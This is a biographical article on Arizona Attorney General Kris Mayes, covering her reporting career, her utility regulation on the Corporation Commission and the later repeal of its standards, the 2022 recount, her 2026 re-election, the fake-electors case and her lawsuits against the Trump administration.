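# Kris Mayes: Reporter, Utility Regulator, Professor and Attorney General of Arizona

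## The two offices, and her early career in journalism and politics

Kris Mayes is the Attorney General of Arizona, the state's elected chief legal officer, who sues on its behalf and prosecutes certain crimes. She took office in January 2023 and won a second four-year term in November 2026. She is a Democrat but was a Republican until 2019. Before becoming attorney general, she reported for newspapers, worked in a governor's press operation, regulated utilities for seven years and was a professor of energy law.

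Her public record comes mostly from two offices. From 2003 to 2010 she sat on the Arizona Corporation Commission, the elected state body that sets prices and rules for Arizona's privately owned utilities. She had one of five votes, and a majority could change what people paid for electricity. As Attorney General she can decide by herself whom to sue, but she has to win the case in court.

### The Arizona Corporation Commission

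Every American state has some kind of utility regulator, and in most states the governor or legislature picks its members, but Arizonans elect theirs. *Corporation Commission Divisions*, the Arizona Corporation Commission's description of its own work, lists Arizona as one of 13 states with elected commissioners and one of only seven whose constitutions create the commission. Voters statewide elect five commissioners to four-year terms, with a limit of two consecutive terms, and the commissioners choose their own chair. The governor fills vacancies until the next general election, which is how Mayes first joined.

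The state constitution created the Commission in 1912 to balance the power of large corporations, particularly the railroads, against the needs of ordinary citizens, as the agency explains in *AZ Investor*. The Commission registers companies, polices the sale of securities and inspects gas pipelines and railroad crossings, but its work on utility prices gets most of the public attention.

The argument for having the state set electricity prices is that there is no competition to hold them down. An electric company such as Arizona Public Service (APS) belongs to private shareholders but is the only supplier in its territory, so a household that dislikes the price cannot switch to a rival. Article 15, Section 3 of the constitution requires the Commission to set "just and reasonable rates". In return, the company gets an opportunity, but not a guarantee, to earn a fair profit on what it has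 invested. A badly run utility can still earn less than the Commission allowed for.

A rate case is the proceeding in which a utility asks the Commission for permission to change its prices. Utilities typically go through one every three to five years, and it can last 12 to 18 months, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *What is a rate case?* (2026). The utility bases its request on what it spent and invested during a "test year", a recent twelve-month period. A guide from the Residential Utility Consumer Office (RUCO), a state agency that represents household customers, describes adjustments the utility may propose to those figures. It can count a pay rise that began in June as if it had started in January, adjust sales figures for an unusually hot summer, and include costs that arose after the test year if they are known and measurable.

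The Commission's staff then audits the books and makes its own recommendation. RUCO, the Attorney General, environmental groups and large customers such as Walmart often join the case. An administrative law judge employed by the Commission hears witnesses under cross-examination and writes a recommended order. The commissioners adopt or amend that order at a public meeting. A losing party has 20 days to ask for reconsideration and can then go to the Arizona Court of Appeals, but the new prices take effect in the meantime.

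What all this procedure has to settle is a fairly short sum:

*yearly revenue from customers = approved costs + (approved investment × approved rate of return)*

The parties argue over each term. They dispute whether customers should pay for a given expense, whether the company needed a power plant and built it prudently, and how much shareholders should earn. Once the total is fixed, they also argue about how to divide it among households, businesses and other classes of customer.

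In the spring of 2026, APS and Tucson Electric Power were each asking for a rate increase of about 14 percent, which would have affected nearly 2 million customers. APS wanted a 10.7 percent return on equity (the profit on shareholders' own money), and Tucson Electric Power wanted 10.5 percent. The consumer agency RUCO and the Commission's staff argued for something closer to 9 percent, while Mayes, taking part as Attorney General, proposed 6. For every $1 billion of shareholders' money, the gap between 10.7 and 6 percent costs customers $47 million a year, before taxes. The companies argue that investors will put their money elsewhere if the return is too low. Michael Patten, a lawyer for Tucson Electric Power, argued that the company needed a competitive return to stay financially stable and meet its capital needs.

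Commissioners have limited freedom to refuse a rate increase. Cynthia Zwick, RUCO's director, told Arizona Capitol Times that a plain no is "very unlikely to happen", because the Commission cannot decline to hear a request. If a utility has spent its money prudently, the rates are supposed to cover it. The Arizona Attorney General's Office noted in a legal opinion that the constitution gives the power over rates to the Commission as a body, not to its individual members. A commissioner with a program therefore needs two colleagues to vote for it.

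### The Attorney General

Arizona's constitution creates the office of Attorney General but leaves its powers to the legislature. In some other states, the attorney general also has common law authority, which comes from court decisions rather than statutes. Justice Bolick (2020) wrote for Arizona's supreme court in *State ex rel. Mark Brnovich v. ABOR* that the state's attorney general has no such authority. Mayes can therefore sue on her own initiative only when a law allows it.

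That ruling came in a suit that Mark Brnovich, her Republican predecessor, brought against the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the public universities. Five of his six claims rested on the state constitution's requirement that university instruction be "as nearly free as possible". He argued that he could bring them under a general statute that has the Attorney General "prosecute and defend" cases in which the state has an interest. But in a 1960 decision, the court had reasoned that the Attorney General is the lawyer for state agencies and cannot sue them unless a statute specifically permits it.

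The justices agreed with Brnovich that to "prosecute" a case can include starting one, but they still threw out the five claims. They reasoned that the legislature would have had no reason to pass more than a hundred statutes since 1960, each letting the Attorney General bring a particular kind of action, if the general statute already covered everything. They let him pursue his sixth claim, that the Board was illegally subsidizing tuition for students who were not lawfully in the country, because one of those statutes lets the Attorney General sue to stop or recover illegal payments of public money.

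The specific statutes cover, among other things, consumer fraud, racketeering, claims to public land and city ordinances that conflict with state law. The Arizona Legislature lists the office's standing duties in section 41-193, *Department of law*. The office represents Arizona in federal court, supervises the county attorneys and must give a written legal opinion to any legislator or state officer who asks for one on a question about their office. About 400 lawyers do this work, according to Kris Mayes's campaign website. The Arizona Attorney General's Office says in *About the Office of Attorney General* that its lawyers may not advise or represent private individuals.

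Criminal cases belong mainly to Arizona's county attorneys, and the Attorney General has a defined share of them. The best guide to that share is the list of crimes for which a state grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges, may indict. In section 21-422, *Powers and duties*, the legislature included:

- bribery, obstruction of justice and corrupt conduct by anyone on the public payroll;
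- fraud, theft, gambling and drug offenses that cross county lines;
- crimes in the running of businesses, banks, insurers and pension funds;
- sexual exploitation of children by computer, where the conduct reaches beyond one county;
- crimes against vulnerable adults;
- any other crime that a county attorney refers in writing, if the Attorney General accepts it in writing.

The Attorney General prosecutes every indictment that a state grand jury returns. Under section 21-427, *Attendance of prosecuting attorney*, she can also file a complaint without a grand jury for any crime on the list. The list does not include an ordinary burglary or murder in a single county. County attorneys keep their full authority over the listed crimes, so for many offenses either the Attorney General or a county attorney could bring the case.

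### The Consumer Fraud Act

The Consumer Fraud Act is one of the broadest statutes that let the Attorney General sue. Its central ban, section 44-1522, *Unlawful practices*, outlaws deception, unfair practices, false promises and misrepresentation "in connection with the sale or advertisement of any merchandise". Leaving out a material fact can also break the law if the seller meant others to rely on its absence. The Act does not require this intent for false statements.

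The definitions in section 44-1521 widen the ban considerably. "Merchandise" includes services, real estate and intangibles, so the Act covers software subscriptions as well as used cars. A "sale" includes an offer or attempt to sell for any consideration, meaning anything of value given in exchange. An "advertisement" includes any spoken or written attempt to induce a person to acquire an interest in merchandise, and the legislature did not mention payment in this definition.

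The state also does not need to find a victim. A practice is unlawful "whether or not any person has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged thereby", so the Attorney General can act on the advertisement alone. Consumers can also sue, within one year of the violation according to the legal guide *Consumer Protection*. According to a legal text on vLex, they must show, unlike the state, that the false statement led to an injury, but they do not have to show that the seller intended to deceive.

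If the Attorney General investigates and concludes that someone has broken the Act, she can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. Under section 44-1528, *Remedies*, the judge can also order the defendant to return money or property to the people who lost it. The judge can make the defendant hand over profits, or even gross receipts, to a state fund for consumers, and can bar the defendant from a particular trade. If a defendant seems about to hide assets or leave the state, the Attorney General can ask the court to put a receiver in control of those assets without first giving the defendant a hearing.

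A court can also impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation under section 44-1531, *Violations; civil penalties*. A violation is wilful if the person knew or should have known that the conduct was of a forbidden kind. The fine is higher for disobeying a court order under the Act, up to $25,000 per violation under section 44-1532.

These sums are small for a large company, but they apply to each violation. A thousand wilful violations could cost a defendant up to $10 million, and a million could cost up to $10 billion. The legislature put no rule for counting violations in the penalty section, so the total can depend heavily on whether a judge counts advertisements, customers or transactions. The legislature also invited Arizona judges to look to the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, and to federal court decisions when deciding what makes a practice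 unfair or deceptive.

### From the student newspaper to the governor's staff

Mayes had no early plan to practice law. Growing up in Prescott, a town in the mountains north of Phoenix, she cared about writing and politics, according to *Kris Mayes praises Flinn Scholarship's impact on road from Prescott* (Powell, 2023). "I think growing up I saw myself as governor," she told Powell, who wrote the profile for the foundation that had paid for her undergraduate degree.

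Mayes studied political science at Arizona State University and was editor-in-chief of the State Press, the student newspaper. The fullest account of these years is ASU News' *Mayes chosen to head new program on law, sustainability*, a promotional but specific announcement that the university published when it hired her in 2010. According to the announcement, she interned in Washington for Bob Stump, a Republican congressman from Arizona, and in South Africa at the Johannesburg Star. She won a Truman Scholarship, a national award for students planning careers in public service, reached the final round for a Rhodes scholarship and graduated as valedictorian.

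Her first job was as a reporter at the Phoenix Gazette, an afternoon paper. She then covered the legislature for The Arizona Republic, the largest newspaper in the state. She left for New York to take a master's degree in public administration at Columbia University, and "came rushing home", as she told Powell, as soon as she could. Back at the Republic, she was assigned to the 2000 presidential race, which suited both her interests, and covered four Republicans: John McCain, the senator from Arizona; George W. Bush, then governor of Texas; the former vice president Dan Quayle; and the publisher Steve Forbes.

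That work led to a book, *Spin Priests: Campaign Advisors and the 2000 Race for the White House*, which Mayes wrote with Charles Kelly. Xlibris, a self-publishing company, released it in May 2001, and the bookseller Schweitzer lists it at 247 pages. The book is more about the hired strategists than the candidates. According to its blurb, these advisers shaped the contest by steering McCain's "Straight Talk Express", the campaign bus on which he talked freely with reporters, and by rescuing Bush after his defeat in the New Hampshire primary. They also polished Quayle's damaged image and struggled to make Forbes popular. Mayes had covered all four candidates for the Republic.

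After the campaign, Mayes enrolled in law school at Arizona State. While still a student, she became press secretary to Janet Napolitano's campaign for governor, although Mayes was a Republican and Napolitano a Democrat. Napolitano was then Arizona's Attorney General and the first woman elected to the office, which Mayes would later win.

Accounts of Mayes's work for Napolitano differ slightly. ASU News dates her campaign job to 2001 and lists her as communications director in 2002 and 2003. Powell calls her the governor's press secretary, and the official biography from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) mentions only a senior role in the administration in the early 2000s. Napolitano was elected in November 2002 and took office in January 2003, so Mayes could hardly have joined the governor's staff earlier. Mayes most likely joined the campaign in 2001 or 2002, stayed through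 the election and ran communications for the new governor for much of 2003.

She later told Powell that she had enjoyed writing about politicians as a journalist, "but ultimately I knew I wanted to serve in some capacity." In October 2003 Napolitano appointed her to an open seat on the Commission. She graduated from law school with high honors, but the state bar did not admit her to practice until January 2005, fifteen months after she had started ruling on rate cases.

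## Regulating utilities and teaching energy law, 2003–2022

### A vacant seat and two elections

Mayes took the seat of Jim Irvin, a commissioner who resigned on September 23, 2003, during an impeachment investigation. His trouble began in 1999, when Southern Union of Houston and Oneok were bidding for Southwest Gas, a Las Vegas utility with 800,000 customers in Arizona. Southern Union offered $90 million more, but Southwest Gas chose Oneok, and Southern Union sued Irvin for interfering. In December 2002 a jury found that he had improperly influenced the bidding and ordered him to pay $60 million in punitive damages, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Questions mount for Arizona regulator*. Voters had re-elected him a month earlier, during the trial.

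The Arizona House then had a special prosecutor, Melvin McDonald, look into impeachment. His 353-page report found grounds for it, according to Arizona Capitol Times' *Impeachment Report* (2003), but Irvin had resigned two weeks earlier. In the days after the resignation, Arizona Capitol Times (2003) reported that Mayes, then Governor Napolitano's spokeswoman, said the governor was taking her time over a replacement. In October, Napolitano appointed Mayes to replace Irvin.

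Mayes defended the seat in a 2004 special election. With no Democrat on the ballot, she beat the Libertarian Rick Fowlkes with 75 percent of the vote. In 2006 she ran for a full four-year term and finished first among five candidates for two seats. Her colleagues made her chair in January 2009, and she held that post until she left the Commission in December 2010 because of term limits.

### The Renewable Energy Standard

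Arizona had a renewable energy rule before Mayes arrived, but its requirement peaked at 1.1 percent of a utility's power in 2007, according to FMLink's *Arizona requires 15 percent renewable power by 2025* (2006). In January 2004 the Arizona Corporation Commission told its staff to start work on changes. Almost three years later, it adopted the resulting Renewable Energy Standard in its *Opinion and Order* (2006), which also summarizes the letters that commissioners, companies and residents sent during the process.

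Mayes pushed for more rooftop solar. In May 2005 she wrote that the staff's draft lacked specific language on net metering, which credits solar panel owners for the power they send to the grid, and on standard terms for connecting panels to the grid. She also wanted a larger share for distributed solar, which is generated at or near where it is used, such as on a roof.

The Arizona Administrative Code's *Annual Renewable Energy Requirement* (2007) lists the yearly percentages. They rose from 1.25 percent of a utility's retail sales in 2006 to 5 percent in 2015, by a quarter or half a point a year, and then by one point a year to 15 percent in 2025. To comply, a utility had to obtain renewable energy credits, which represented kilowatt-hours from an eligible source. It could save credits for a later year but could use each one only once.

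Part of the requirement had to come from distributed generation: 5 percent of it in 2007, rising to 30 percent after 2011. Half of this distributed share had to come from homes and half from other sites that the utility did not own, according to the Clean Energy Authority's *Renewable Energy Standard*. A utility that sold 1 billion kilowatt-hours every year would have needed these amounts, in millions of kilowatt-hours:

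| Year | Share of sales | Renewable energy | Of which distributed | Of which from homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3.5% | 35 | 10.5 | 5.25 |
| 2015 | 5% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2020 | 10% | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| 2025 | 15% | 150 | 45 | 22.5 |

The 30 percent distributed requirement applied only to the renewable part of a utility's energy. When the university announced her appointment in 2010, ASU News described it as 30 percent of a utility's energy, which would have meant 300 million kilowatt-hours for this company in 2012 instead of 10.5 million.

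The rule also did not apply to every utility. The Clean Air Task Force (2025) puts the rule's coverage at 59 percent of the electricity sold to customers in Arizona.

Customers paid for the program through a surcharge on their bills. Some of the money went to households that installed solar panels, which led to the complaint about subsidies. Families that could not afford a system still paid the surcharge. Tucson Electric Power told the Commission that an average home system in 2004 cost $21,811, or $15,051 after rebates and state tax credits.

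Mike Gleason, another commissioner, questioned the cost most persistently. In August 2005 he calculated that the draft rule would cost an average household $33.66 in 2006 and $153.49 a year by 2025. His figures included back-up power for hours without sun or wind. The state's solar industry association and several allies replied that he might have left out the savings from replacing other power that customers would have paid for. They also said utilities would not need more conventional plants than they would have built anyway.

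The utilities mostly argued over terms. Tucson Electric Power called itself an ardent supporter of the existing rule and its development. APS wanted enough money to cover the full cost, and it objected to penalties for missing the distributed target because it could not make customers install rooftop panels. It estimated the cost of the rooftop solar it would need in 2010 at about $60 million.

The Commission adopted the standard on November 14, 2006. Mayes voted with the 4–1 majority, according to Axios' *Mayes hints at possible legal action* (2025). The majority found that Arizona's utilities relied too heavily on fossil fuels, which are subject to price swings and delivery failures, and that renewable energy would also cut pollution.

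The dissenting commissioner wrote that nobody knew what the standard would cost and that the rules let utilities charge customers the full amount. The commissioner also disputed the claim that solar and wind power would make supply more reliable, since neither produces power on demand, and asked why the Commission had not considered coal and nuclear plants if the purpose was reliable service at reasonable prices. The last objection was that the Commission had no authority to make such a rule.

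### The energy efficiency standard

The next big rule, an energy efficiency standard, raised the question of authority again. On January 9, 2009, in her first days as chair, Mayes proposed a workshop on energy efficiency. This led to many meetings with utilities, large customers and environmental groups, and the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Opinion and Order* (2010) then adopted the standard that August. The vote was unanimous, according to ACEEE, a nonprofit that promotes energy efficiency.

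Efficiency means getting the same service from less electricity, for example by replacing an old air conditioner. The standard required utilities to run programs that helped customers do this, and utilities could also count measures that moved demand away from peak hours toward their targets. By 2020, a utility's cumulative savings had to equal 22 percent of its previous year's sales. The first year's target was 1.25 percent, according to EnergyBot's *Energy Efficiency Standards in Arizona*.

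If the same utility sold 1 billion kilowatt-hours in 2019, it needed savings of 220 million kilowatt-hours in 2020. Those savings had built up since 2011, so its sales did not have to fall by 22 percent in a year, and new customers could push total sales up in the meantime. ASU News mistakenly gave the deadline as 2010, but the Commission adopted the standard only in August of that year, and the first target was for 2011.

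The Commission based its authority on the constitution's clause on "just and reasonable" rates and on *Arizona Corporation Commission v. Woods*, a 1992 Arizona Supreme Court ruling. The court had held that the Commission may make rules reasonably necessary for setting rates, and that courts should defer to its judgment of what is necessary. On this view, an efficiency rule is a rule about rates, because the amount of power customers use determines how many plants they must pay for.

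Besides setting quotas through the two standards, the Commission changed how utilities plan. According to a later Commission document, it amended its resource planning rules in June 2010 to require utilities to consider renewable power, distributed generation and lower demand alongside their own power plants when forecasting their future needs.

### The repeals

For about ten years after Mayes left, commissioners kept both standards and talked about raising them. APS and Tucson Electric Power supported a proposal to extend the efficiency standard by ten years, but the Commission dismissed it 3–2, according to PIRG, a consumer advocacy group that wanted the extension.

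In February 2024 the Commission voted 4–1 to have its staff draft repeals of the renewable energy and energy efficiency standards, the Arizona Daily Independent reported in *Corporation Commission Begins Process to Repeal Renewable and Energy Efficiency Mandates* (2024). The Commission, by then all Republican, voted 5–0 to repeal the renewable standard on March 4, 2026, and 4–0 to repeal the efficiency standard on July 8.

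By then, utilities had met both targets. The commissioners argued that the mandates had achieved their purpose and that renewable energy could compete without help. They put the renewable surcharges since 2006 at more than $2.3 billion in the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Votes to Eliminate Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff (REST) Rules* (2026). Their main example of waste was Solana, a solar plant that sells power to APS under a 30-year contract. The Commission's *Chairman Myers Votes with ACC to Repeal Outdated Renewable Mandates* (2026) reports that APS customers paid Solana 15 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, when the market price for solar was 2.5 cents.

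Repeal does not cancel that contract, which runs through 2043. According to Axios, an economic analysis for the Commission found that ending the renewable standard might lower household bills by $1 to $2 a month. Gleason's much higher prediction of $153 a year for 2025 covered the whole cost of the standard, while the analysis included only the costs customers could still avoid.

The commissioners objected that under the efficiency mandate, poorer customers were subsidizing richer ones, such as buyers of newly built homes. The chair, Nick Myers, said in the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC Repeals Outdated Electric Energy Efficiency Standards Rules Eliminating Surcharges* (2026) that the mandate "basically handed a blank check to utilities". Programs the Commission has already approved will continue, and it will judge new ones case by case.

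Another commissioner, Rachel Walden, went further and said that the rules "were not based on any cost effectiveness tests" (Garcia, 2025, *Commissioner Walden Votes to Eliminate Programs That Drive Up Costs to Arizonans*). The text of the 2010 decision contradicts her, stating that the rules require programs to be cost-effective and set standards for analyzing whether they are.

As Attorney General, Mayes has fought both repeals. She told the Commission in August 2025 that she would support modernizing the renewable standard but that repealing it was unlawful. In her office's *Attorney General Mayes Challenges Corporation Commission's Repeal of Renewable Energy Standards*, she argued that the commissioners had broken their own procedures by voting before the required economic analysis was finished, so the public could never comment on it.

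Mayes could also block a repeal, because it needs the Attorney General's approval to take effect. Canary Media calls this step typically uneventful, but in May 2026 her office refused to approve the repeal of the renewable standard. It did approve the repeal of a separate efficiency standard for gas utilities, more than 90 days late according to the Commission.

The commissioners responded that she was abusing her office to protect a rule she had voted for. They said that the Attorney General may check a repeal's form and general legal authority but not its merits, and they authorized their lawyers to explore next steps. Their general counsel, Thomas Van Flein, said in the Arizona Corporation Commission's *ACC to Explore Options After Disapproval of Renewable Energy Standard and Tariff* (2026) that the state supreme court had settled the matter over 30 years ago. He most likely meant the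 *Woods* case, which Mayes's Commission had used to justify the efficiency standard. Her office's stated reason for disapproving the repeal was that the Commission had violated its own rulemaking process, so the dispute may depend on whether her review covers procedural failures.

Mayes asked the Commission to reverse its repeal of the energy efficiency rules and rehear the matter, partly because she disputed its claim that the rules had expired at the end of 2020. In *Attorney General Mayes Challenges Corporation Commission's Repeal of Energy Efficiency Rules*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office replied that 2020 was the deadline for the 22 percent target and that the rules contained no expiry date. However, ACEEE, which supported the standard, had written in 2020 that it was "set to expire in December".

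### Did she save consumers billions?

Kris Mayes's campaign website says that her leadership on the Commission "saved Arizona consumers billions of dollars" but gives no calculation. The best support for the claim is the efficiency standard. ACEEE and PIRG, which both campaigned for the standard, credit it with saving customers more than $1.4 billion in its first decade. ACEEE also estimates that it returned almost $4 in benefits for each dollar spent.

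The Arizona Corporation Commission (2025) says the same programs cost customers more than $1 billion in surcharges. If the $1.4 billion does not already subtract what customers paid, most of the gain disappears. Even if it does, $1.4 billion falls short of "billions", although efficient equipment keeps saving power for years and the total may have grown since 2020.

There is no comparable estimate of savings from the renewable standard. Mayes argues that it helps keep prices down, but the Solana contract cost customers more than power bought on the market would have.

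Her critics overstate their case too. Myers said the mandates made customers pay "almost $4 billion more than they should have". That figure is close to the total surcharges the Commission says customers paid under the two standards, but it doesn't subtract the value of what they received. Even with Solana, APS had paid $1.125 billion for power that the Commission valued at about $850 million, so roughly three quarters of the money bought electricity at market value.

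The efficiency standard probably saved customers money, perhaps more than $1 billion, while the renewable standard probably raised bills somewhat. Mayes shared responsibility for both standards with others.

### Arizona State University

Mayes went straight from the Commission to the law school where she had earned her degree. "I never thought I would be a professor," she said when the university hired her. She directed the school's new Program on Law and Sustainability from January 2011 to November 2014. She then stayed on as a professor and ran the university's Utility of the Future Center and Energy Policy Innovation Council, according to ASU News' *Renewable energy law expert appointed director at ASU*.

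She taught utility law, with an emphasis on renewable energy and efficiency. The program also planned to have students work on projects with companies, utilities and governments. In *Arizona State's Law School Breaks Ground with Sustainability Program*, an article in the American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, she said students should learn practical skills such as how to write a contract for putting renewable energy into a building or how to make a fleet of vehicles more sustainable. Steven McKinney, who chaired the association's environment and energy section, told the magazine that few lawyers would specialize in sustainability but many would need to know something about it.

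Her main argument in these years came out of her work on the efficiency standard. She said that utilities make money by selling more of their product, so "the incentives are all wrong" for conservation.

The way regulators set prices explains why. Suppose a utility has $100 million a year in fixed costs, such as wires and power plants, and expects to sell 1 billion kilowatt-hours. The Commission lets it charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. If customers then insulate their homes and use 5 percent less, the company collects $5 million less, but its fixed costs stay the same. It has to absorb the loss until its next rate case. If customers use 5 percent more, it keeps the extra $5 million.

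The 2010 standard partly addressed this problem by letting a utility ask the Commission in a rate case to make up revenue lost through efficiency programs, and request a bonus for good performance. Mayes wanted law schools and regulators to work on new rate structures that would go further.

She also argued in 2010 that laws, regulations and policies were "not changing as fast as the technology", and she called the pace of reform "way too slow". While directing the program, she joined the board of the Energy Foundation, a partnership of large donors that promotes renewable energy and efficiency, according to ASU News' *Mayes appointed to the Energy Foundation Board of Directors*.

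## Two elections and the main work of the Attorney General's office

Mayes left the Republican Party in 2019, citing the spread of Trumpism within it, and became a Democrat. In 2021 she entered the race for Attorney General, an office no Democrat had won since 2006.

Mayes had no opponent on the ballot in the 2022 Democratic primary. Six Republicans competed for their party's nomination. Abraham Hamadeh, a former county prosecutor and Army captain endorsed by Donald Trump, won with a third of the vote.

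### The 2022 recount

When the counties finished counting in November 2022, Mayes led by 510 votes out of more than 2.5 million. The certified lead was 511, or about 0.02 percent. Arizona law requires a recount when the margin is half a percent or less, so a judge ordered one on December 5 and announced the result on December 29. Mayes had won by 1,254,809 votes to 1,254,529, a lead of 280 votes, or 0.011 percent of the votes cast.

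Both candidates gained votes in the recount. Hamadeh picked up 427, as Sievers reported for the Arizona Mirror, and Mayes picked up 196. Most of the change came from one county:

| | Mayes | Hamadeh | Mayes's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified count | 1,254,613 | 1,254,102 | 511 |
| Change in Pinal County | +115 | +392 | −277 |
| Change in all other counties | +81 | +35 | +46 |
| Recount | 1,254,809 | 1,254,529 | 280 |

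Pinal County, between Phoenix and Tucson, had missed 507 votes for the two candidates in its first count. County officials attributed this to human error. Pinal leans Republican, and more than three quarters of the missing votes were for Hamadeh. In the rest of the state, the recount slightly helped Mayes.

Hamadeh went to court before the recount began. His first suit failed because Arizona allows election challenges only after the state has certified the result, so he filed again in December in Mohave County. He argued that mistakes and omissions by election officials had led to a wrong count, but did not allege fraud. Judge Lee Jantzen dismissed one claim, about early ballots, and let the rest go to a hearing, though Mayes objected. On December 23, after a three-hour hearing, he ruled against Hamadeh. "You just haven't proven your case," he told Hamadeh's lawyer, who had acknowledged that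 his findings were insufficient.

The recount result came six days later and gave Hamadeh a better argument than he had at the hearing. In January 2023, with Mayes already in office, he asked for a new trial because the recount had revealed discrepancies that the judge had not known about. But the final total already included the missing Pinal votes, and he was still 280 behind, so he needed to find more mistakes elsewhere to win. Jantzen denied the request in July, writing that election law did not allow a new trial with extended discovery (the stage when each side can demand evidence from the other). He also found no new evidence that had been unavailable to Hamadeh the first time.

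Hamadeh also tried to go straight to the Arizona Supreme Court, which told him to start with the Court of Appeals. The justices found that he and his lawyers had misrepresented whether they had sought a final judgment from Jantzen. They ordered him to pay more than $55,000 toward the legal fees of Mayes and the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes.

### Re-election in 2026

A year before Mayes faced voters again, a Republican lobbyist called her the most vulnerable Democrat in statewide office, according to Axios' *Kris Mayes' legal approach under spotlight in 2026 Arizona AG race* (2025). A consultant thought her many lawsuits against the Trump administration could drive away the independents and moderate Republicans she needed.

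Her opponent was Warren Petersen, the state Senate president. He had beaten Rodney Glassman, a military reserve lawyer, in a primary mostly about which of them had more relevant legal experience, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). The Associated Press had called the general election for Mayes by the next day (Schutsky, 2026, *Arizona Attorney General Kris Mayes wins reelection, Associated Press calls race*). She won by 1,414,242 votes to 1,132,437, or 55.5 to 44.5 percent.

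Her margin of 281,805 votes was about a thousand times her 2022 margin, although the total vote was nearly the same. She gained about 159,000 votes, and Petersen got about 122,000 fewer than Hamadeh had. Any votes she lost because of the lawsuits were too few to put her seat at risk.

### The prosecution over the 2020 electors

When she took office, Mayes said her priorities were fentanyl, water and staffing, according to Arizona PBS's *Vote recount confirms Democrat Kris Mayes wins race for Arizona Attorney General* (2023). Her most prominent criminal case, however, was about the 2020 presidential election.

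Americans choose a president through electors, whom each state appoints according to its popular vote. Joe Biden won Arizona by 10,457 votes, so the state's 11 electors were Democrats. Eleven Republicans nevertheless signed and submitted to Congress a document falsely claiming that Trump had won Arizona. Mayes's office began investigating soon after she took office. Some Democrats complained that she was moving too slowly, because grand juries in other states were already bringing charges, according to Fronteras Desk's *Arizona grand jury indicts 11 Republican 'fake electors'*.

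In April 2024 a state grand jury indicted 18 people: the 11 signers, five lawyers who worked for Trump and two of his former aides. The best known were Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, and Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff. The charges included fraud, forgery and conspiracy, according to *Attorney General Mayes Announces State Grand Jury Indictments*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office.

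Some of the signers said the document was a precaution, because if Trump won his court challenges, there might be little time to produce a new slate of electors before Congress counted the votes on January 6. Defense lawyers also relied on the Electoral Count Act, the 1887 federal law on how Congress counts electoral votes. They argued that in 2020 the law allowed a state to send more than one slate if the result was in dispute. Congress amended it in 2022 to allow only one.

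That law eventually stopped the case. In May 2025 Judge Sam Myers ruled that prosecutors should have given the grand jurors the text of the Act, and he ordered them to present the case again. The defendants argued that the Act showed they had done nothing wrong. If they were right, the jurors might have refused to indict.

Mayes appealed instead of going back to a grand jury. After the Court of Appeals declined to hear the appeal, her prosecutor made three arguments to the state supreme court, according to Axios' *Mayes appeals to Arizona Supreme Court in "fake electors" case* (2025). He said the jurors had seen the relevant portions of the Act, so leaving out the rest was harmless. He also said it was not their job to decide whether the defendants had read the Act correctly, and that the state had no duty to show jurors a federal law that was not a criminal statute.

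Eleven days before that appeal, Axios' *AG Kris Mayes wavers on Arizona fake electors case* (2025) reported that she had signaled she might drop the prosecution.

The supreme court rejected her appeal in early June 2026, which left her until June 19 to start new grand jury proceedings. Her office dismissed the charges on June 18, Billeaud (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Arizona prosecutors dismissing fake elector case but vow to seek new indictment*. Her prosecutors wrote that the case was complex and that they needed time to present the evidence and accommodate defendants who wanted to testify. Dismissing the case allowed them to avoid the deadline and seek a new indictment later.

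In mid-August the charges remained dismissed and Mayes was still promising a new grand jury, according to Michigan Public's *Judge drops Nevada case against electors accused of forging certificate in 2020* (2026). By then courts had also thrown out the cases in Michigan, Georgia and Nevada. Petersen had promised to drop the Arizona case if he won, and News From The States noted that any new indictment would depend on the November election. Mayes won, so the decision remains hers.

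The case has produced few results so far. Three of the 18 defendants resolved their charges before the dismissal. One of the signers, Loraine Pellegrino, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and served about a year of a three-year probation term. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Jenna Ellis, a former Trump lawyer, after she agreed to testify against the others. Trump pardoned all 18 in November 2025, but presidential pardons do not cover state crimes.

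No court has decided whether the remaining defendants committed a crime. Myers ruled on what the grand jurors needed to see. The long delay was partly Mayes's choice, since she could have gone back to a grand jury in May 2025 but spent the next year appealing. A defense lawyer, Dennis Wilenchik, had predicted that she would "string it out" past the 2026 election to please her voters.

### Suing the Trump administration

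Mayes has sued the federal government far more often than she has brought cases like the electors prosecution. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes' Federal Action Lawsuits* lists 40 suits between January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, and April 3, 2026, with more after that. Phoenix New Times' *The latest with all 41 lawsuits Kris Mayes has filed against Trump* counts 41. Counts differ partly because she filed two suits over the same canceled solar program, and an earlier version of the office's list, *Arizona Attorney General's Federal Action Lawsuits*, included only one of them.

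Nearly all of these are joint suits with other states, and her office describes Arizona as a leader or co-leader in only six of the first 40. In most of the others, Arizona joined a coalition of around 15 to 25 plaintiffs, which lets the states share the legal work.

The most common argument is that the president did something only Congress can do, such as withholding money that Congress had approved. Some cases rest on narrower grounds. In one of the two solar suits, the states argue that the Environmental Protection Agency broke its grant agreements, and they want damages, as a private company would in a contract dispute. The $7 billion program was meant to bring solar energy to more than 900,000 low-income households.

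Her biggest success was against Trump's tariffs. In April 2025 Arizona and Oregon led a group of states that sued, arguing that the president could not raise import taxes worldwide without Congress. The Court of International Trade ruled for them, and in February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the emergency law Trump had used did not authorize tariffs. Trump imposed new tariffs on a different legal basis, and Mayes co-led another suit in March.

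She also took part in the states' July 2025 suit over a freeze on $6.8 billion in education money, including $132 million for Arizona. The Education Department had released Arizona's share by August 1, without a final ruling, so it is hard to say how much the suit contributed. In a case about food aid, a judge temporarily blocked the Agriculture Department from demanding recipients' personal data.

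The states did worse when they tried to stop federal layoffs. They won an early order against cuts at the Education Department, but the Supreme Court let the layoffs go ahead. They also won at first in a suit over the firing of probationary employees, those still in their trial period, but lost on appeal, according to The Copper Courier (2025).

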